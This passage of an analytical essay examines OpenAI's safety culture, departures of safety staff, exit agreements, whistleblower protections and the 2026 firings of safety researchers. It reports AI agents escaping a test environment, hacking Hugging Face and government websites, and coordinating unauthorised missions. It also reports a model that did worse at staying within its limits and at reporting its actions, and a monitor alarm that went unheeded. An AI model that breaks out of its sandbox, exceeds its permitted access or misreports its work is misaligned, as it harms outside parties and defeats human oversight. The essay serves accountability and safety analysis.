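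Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on critical safety decisions. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's processes. The board members on it were Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to oversee safety decisions that he was also responsible for as chief executive. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

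Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained by August. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company moved towards products. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

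These departures are some of the best evidence that staff responded to what they saw, which is the third step of the critics' argument. But Kokotajlo acknowledged he could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. He also said some members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, so the loss of the team did not end all its research.

### More teams close

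OpenAI continued to reorganise its safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to prepare for them, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which the outlet calls Superalignment's successor, in February 2026, after 16 months, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

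Later in 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the change, and Saachi Jain replaced him in the interim. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

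Chen's reason is serious because a separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, when changes are hard to make and everyone is waiting for the launch. A team that works with the developers can find faults earlier, but its manager also wants the model to succeed. The structure matters less if senior leaders reliably support a tester who objects, and critics doubted that OpenAI's leaders would.

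Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI Readiness team, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there, the Mendocino Voice reports. After her team closed, OpenAI let its members look for other jobs at the company, but she found none doing the work she wanted, and left. Without such work, she said, it would be "difficult to achieve the mission".

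OpenAI's lawyers pressed her on whether building advanced AI required huge amounts of compute, which the deals with Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

The number of teams OpenAI has closed is a poor measure of its safety work, because a company can close a team and keep its projects, or keep a team and deny it resources, as the Superalignment researchers said OpenAI had done. Altman's own words are more direct evidence of leadership's tone. According to Tech Brew, he told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much of "the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". An OpenAI representative answered "That's not, like, a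 thing" when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction.

### Robinson's essay and the Hugging Face breach

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

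Robinson explained his reasons in an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI's leaders have long argued that early release exposes flaws and gives people time to adapt. Robinson agreed that the company had "thrived by trial and error", but argued that this approach makes periodic failures inevitable and that these failures grow more serious as AI becomes more capable, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

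His main example came from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Thompson (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that the agents coordinated these unauthorised missions and exchanged tens of thousands of messages about them. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese report on Robinson's essay, OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. This time a monitoring system raised an alarm, but the training run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

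The breach matters to the critics' fourth step, that safety suffered, because it was an actual failure that affected another organisation. It also exposes a weakness in the usual defence of iterative deployment. That defence assumes that a company can choose how widely to release a system and learn from limited use, but these agents caused harm during testing, before any such choice. Still, the breach doesn't by itself show that leaders caused the failure by neglecting safety. To judge that, one would want to know whether anyone asked for stronger controls on the test environment and whether a leader refused.

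Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", but that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it sprinted between launches (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. 新智元 reports that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

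This complaint is more about safety culture than any leader's character, but it bears on tone at the top because leaders decide how often to launch and whom to hire. A company that wanted the habits of a nuclear plant could recruit people from one, and it is easier to check whether it has done so than whether its chief executive is sincere. Robinson was also unusually well placed to observe the launches, since he oversaw the reports on their risks.

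OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, Constantin reports.

### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had better evidence of its commitment to safety than a spokesperson's assurances. On 28 September 2026, five days before Robinson's essay appeared, it announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had been due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the following month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model did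 worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised limits and at reporting what it had done.

Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the company had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

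The delay is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up something valuable for safety. The company held the model back on the eve of its annual developer conference because its tests had found a fault. This also weakens the objection to the 2026 merger, because safety staff inside the research organisation could evidently still stop a launch. The delay is consistent with Altman and Brockman's 2024 statement that safety could delay releases.

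But OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. It had paused training after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. AI executives were about to meet President Trump at the White House, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Releasing a model that had just failed tests for unauthorised behaviour would have embarrassed even a company that cared little about safety.

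Robinson presumably knew about the delay when he published his essay, and it did not change his mind. The training pause fits his description of a company that adds safeguards after something goes wrong. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits it less well, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public could use the model. A similar delay with a rival about to launch and no recent scandal would be stronger evidence of what OpenAI's leaders are willing to give up for safety.

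## Could OpenAI staff raise concerns without punishment?

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra only because its testers reported what they found. People decide whether to report bad news partly by looking at what happened to colleagues who did, which is why the Treadway Commission wanted companies to protect employees who complain. A dismissal is an especially strong signal. Everyone hears about it but few people learn the full reason, so anyone who is unsure what is allowed may say less.

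Companies need to protect their secrets, and working on safety doesn't entitle anyone to leak them. To tell whether OpenAI punishes criticism, it would be most useful to compare how it treats critics and other employees who break the same rule. If it dismissed a safety researcher for sharing a document but only warned a salesperson who shared a similar one, staff could reasonably conclude that the researcher was dismissed for criticising the company.

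### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to be sure of keeping their vested equity, the share in the company's value they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox the week Leike and Sutskever resigned.

Under the separation letter OpenAI sent each departing employee, anyone with vested "units", its form of equity, was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's came with lifelong non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as writing that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it". Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Piper thought this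 equity was likely worth millions of dollars, according to an extract on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

Departing employees got nothing new in return, since they already owned the equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

Piper's second report, on 22 May, described how OpenAI applied the pressure. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people signed. One former employee refused and sought legal advice, and OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that it could stop him from selling his equity. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees depend on sales that the company arranges, and equity they can never sell is worth much less.

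The threat could deter criticism even if people doubted that OpenAI would act on it. A former employee with $2 million in vested equity who saw a 5% chance of losing it by criticizing OpenAI publicly would face an expected cost of $100,000, before any legal fees.

### Did leaders know, and did OpenAI carry out the threat?

On 18 May Altman confirmed that OpenAI's exit papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation". He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

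Documents that Piper published four days later made this harder to believe. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. The papers gave that company broad power over former employees' holdings. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then the vice-president of people, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement, according to Gizmodo.

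The signatures are stronger evidence against Kwon than against Altman. Kwon's letter states its condition in one plain sentence, which would be hard to miss when signing. Altman's papers gave OpenAI the power to take back equity, but chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare, and he could have signed these without knowing that staff were using that power to keep people silent. Kwon said that the team had noticed the problem about a month before the story broke, and that the delay in catching it was "on me".

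At least one former colleague, the researcher Todor Markov, did not believe Altman. In a 2025 sworn declaration supporting a brief that 12 former OpenAI employees filed in Musk's lawsuit, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much Altman knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov now works for Anthropic, a rival, and his declaration does not settle what Altman knew. It does show that one researcher judged Altman's character by the affair, which is the second step of the critics' argument.

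OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, whether or not they signed, and Piper's reports did not identify anyone who lost it. That matters to the people concerned, but it is a weak defence of the policy, because a company does not need to carry out a threat that nearly everyone obeys.

OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the second report. It told former employees that it would not cancel their units, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released former staff from their promises unless it had also agreed not to criticise them.

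The agreements were secret, and employees who did not know the terms could not have taken them as a sign of what leaders wanted. Before May 2024, the agreements mainly affected people who were leaving. But they also kept current staff and the public from hearing why those people had left, so the silence of former employees before then is poor evidence that they were content. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign when he left, told Piper that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

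### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, and all five had left the company. The other six signed anonymously; four still worked at OpenAI and two had left. The remaining two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

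All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, while Nanda, the only current employee of another company, gave his. That fits Toner's claim that OpenAI staff feared retaliation, although five people are too few to compare two companies.

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without effective regulation, they said, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal act. For example, if a company had released a model in June 2024 despite a tester's belief that it would help a novice build a weapon, the company would probably have broken no AI safety law, and the tester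 would have had no offence to report.

They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff take concerns to those same bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
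4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the most contentious, because it lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed. An employee who judges wrongly could expose security weaknesses or give a competitor valuable research. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous channel where one exists. But they thought staff should remain free to go to the public until their company created such a channel.

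OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to its anonymous hotline for employees. It later published its full whistleblowing policy, which most of its competitors had still not done a year later. An internal hotline meets only part of what the letter asked for, because employees must trust the company to protect their identity and to act on what they report.

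### The securities complaint and SB 53

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, the markets regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to a whistleblower's reward and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also objected that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They asked the regulator to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

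The gap that the open letter had identified did not affect the complaint, because an SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations. The contracts themselves could therefore be illegal even if employees' concerns about AI involved no crime. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

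California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects them if they report that a company has violated SB 53 itself. Companies may not use contracts to prevent either kind of report. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

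SB 53's protection is narrow in three ways. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who notices a problem may not be covered. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. And the employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. The open letter's signatories also wanted protection for researchers who go to a journalist or an outside safety organisation, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

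### The firings of October 2026

The next dispute centred on contacts with outside safety organisations. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

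Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records together. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each gave their own account in posts on X.

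| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Research on monitoring models' reasoning. Technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. Nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Mikita Balesni | Tests of models' alignment. Commitments between companies to keep models monitorable | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
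| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes |

In their letter, the three also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their own work. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them. They wrote that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

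OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking out. It said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

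More detail came out later in October. OpenAI reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A company investigating a leak has reason to worry about disappearing messages, but many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and it deletes evidence that might have cleared the employees along with any that might have implicated them.

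Outsiders can't resolve the main disagreement without seeing what the three shared and what the rules allowed at the time. OpenAI has published neither. It may have good reasons, since employers seldom discuss personnel matters in public and the information might be sensitive. But Korbak says the company gave him nothing in writing, and those reasons don't explain that, because a private letter to him would have revealed nothing he didn't already know. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

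The three accounts also differ in strength. Wang describes a specific event that OpenAI could confirm or refute from its email records. Balesni says he worked in discussion with board members and top executives and understood that senior leaders supported him, so his defence depends partly on whether they confirm this. If they did, it would be hard to see his outside contacts as a breach of trust. But he could have had approval for the project and still shared something he shouldn't have.

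In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing sensitive material, and that the company had earlier warned him for sending directors a memo about its weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Two such disputes make it more plausible that OpenAI enforces its rules on sharing information more strictly against critics, but safety researchers also talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so they have more chances to break those rules.

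### The effect on the people who stayed

Wang thought the message to colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Colleagues could take that message even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. A researcher who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal can avoid repeating it only by talking to METR less. The three therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. They based their claim that people had become afraid on what they had heard from former colleagues, and they had an obvious interest in presenting their dismissals as a danger to everyone.

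Their letter also contains some of the best testimony in OpenAI's favour. They wrote that until the week they lost their jobs, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and the company encouraged them to draw on independent experts. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for "pacing", a term Wang coined for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety can catch up. The three did not claim that anyone had lost a job for signing. If they are right about the earlier culture, OpenAI had become considerably more open since 2024, and the firings broke with its recent practice.

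The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict its access. On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The three urged OpenAI to keep that promise, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the firings.

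Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems that same month (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*), which outsiders can use as a comparison for OpenAI. If OpenAI gave METR similar access, the fear about METR's work would look mistaken, whatever the reason for the firings.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November.

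The lawmakers also wrote, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin, the executives answered that testing needed to be quick if OpenAI was to keep to its release schedule. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

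Nobody has said that OpenAI punished those two employees, so the case is not evidence of retaliation. It may still damage the company's leaders more than the firings do, because it connects a specific warning, a decision by executives to put the schedule first and a failure that harmed another organisation. However, the account is third-hand, and it does not identify which executives replied or establish whether better monitoring would have stopped the breach. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that what the two employees had asked for could have helped.
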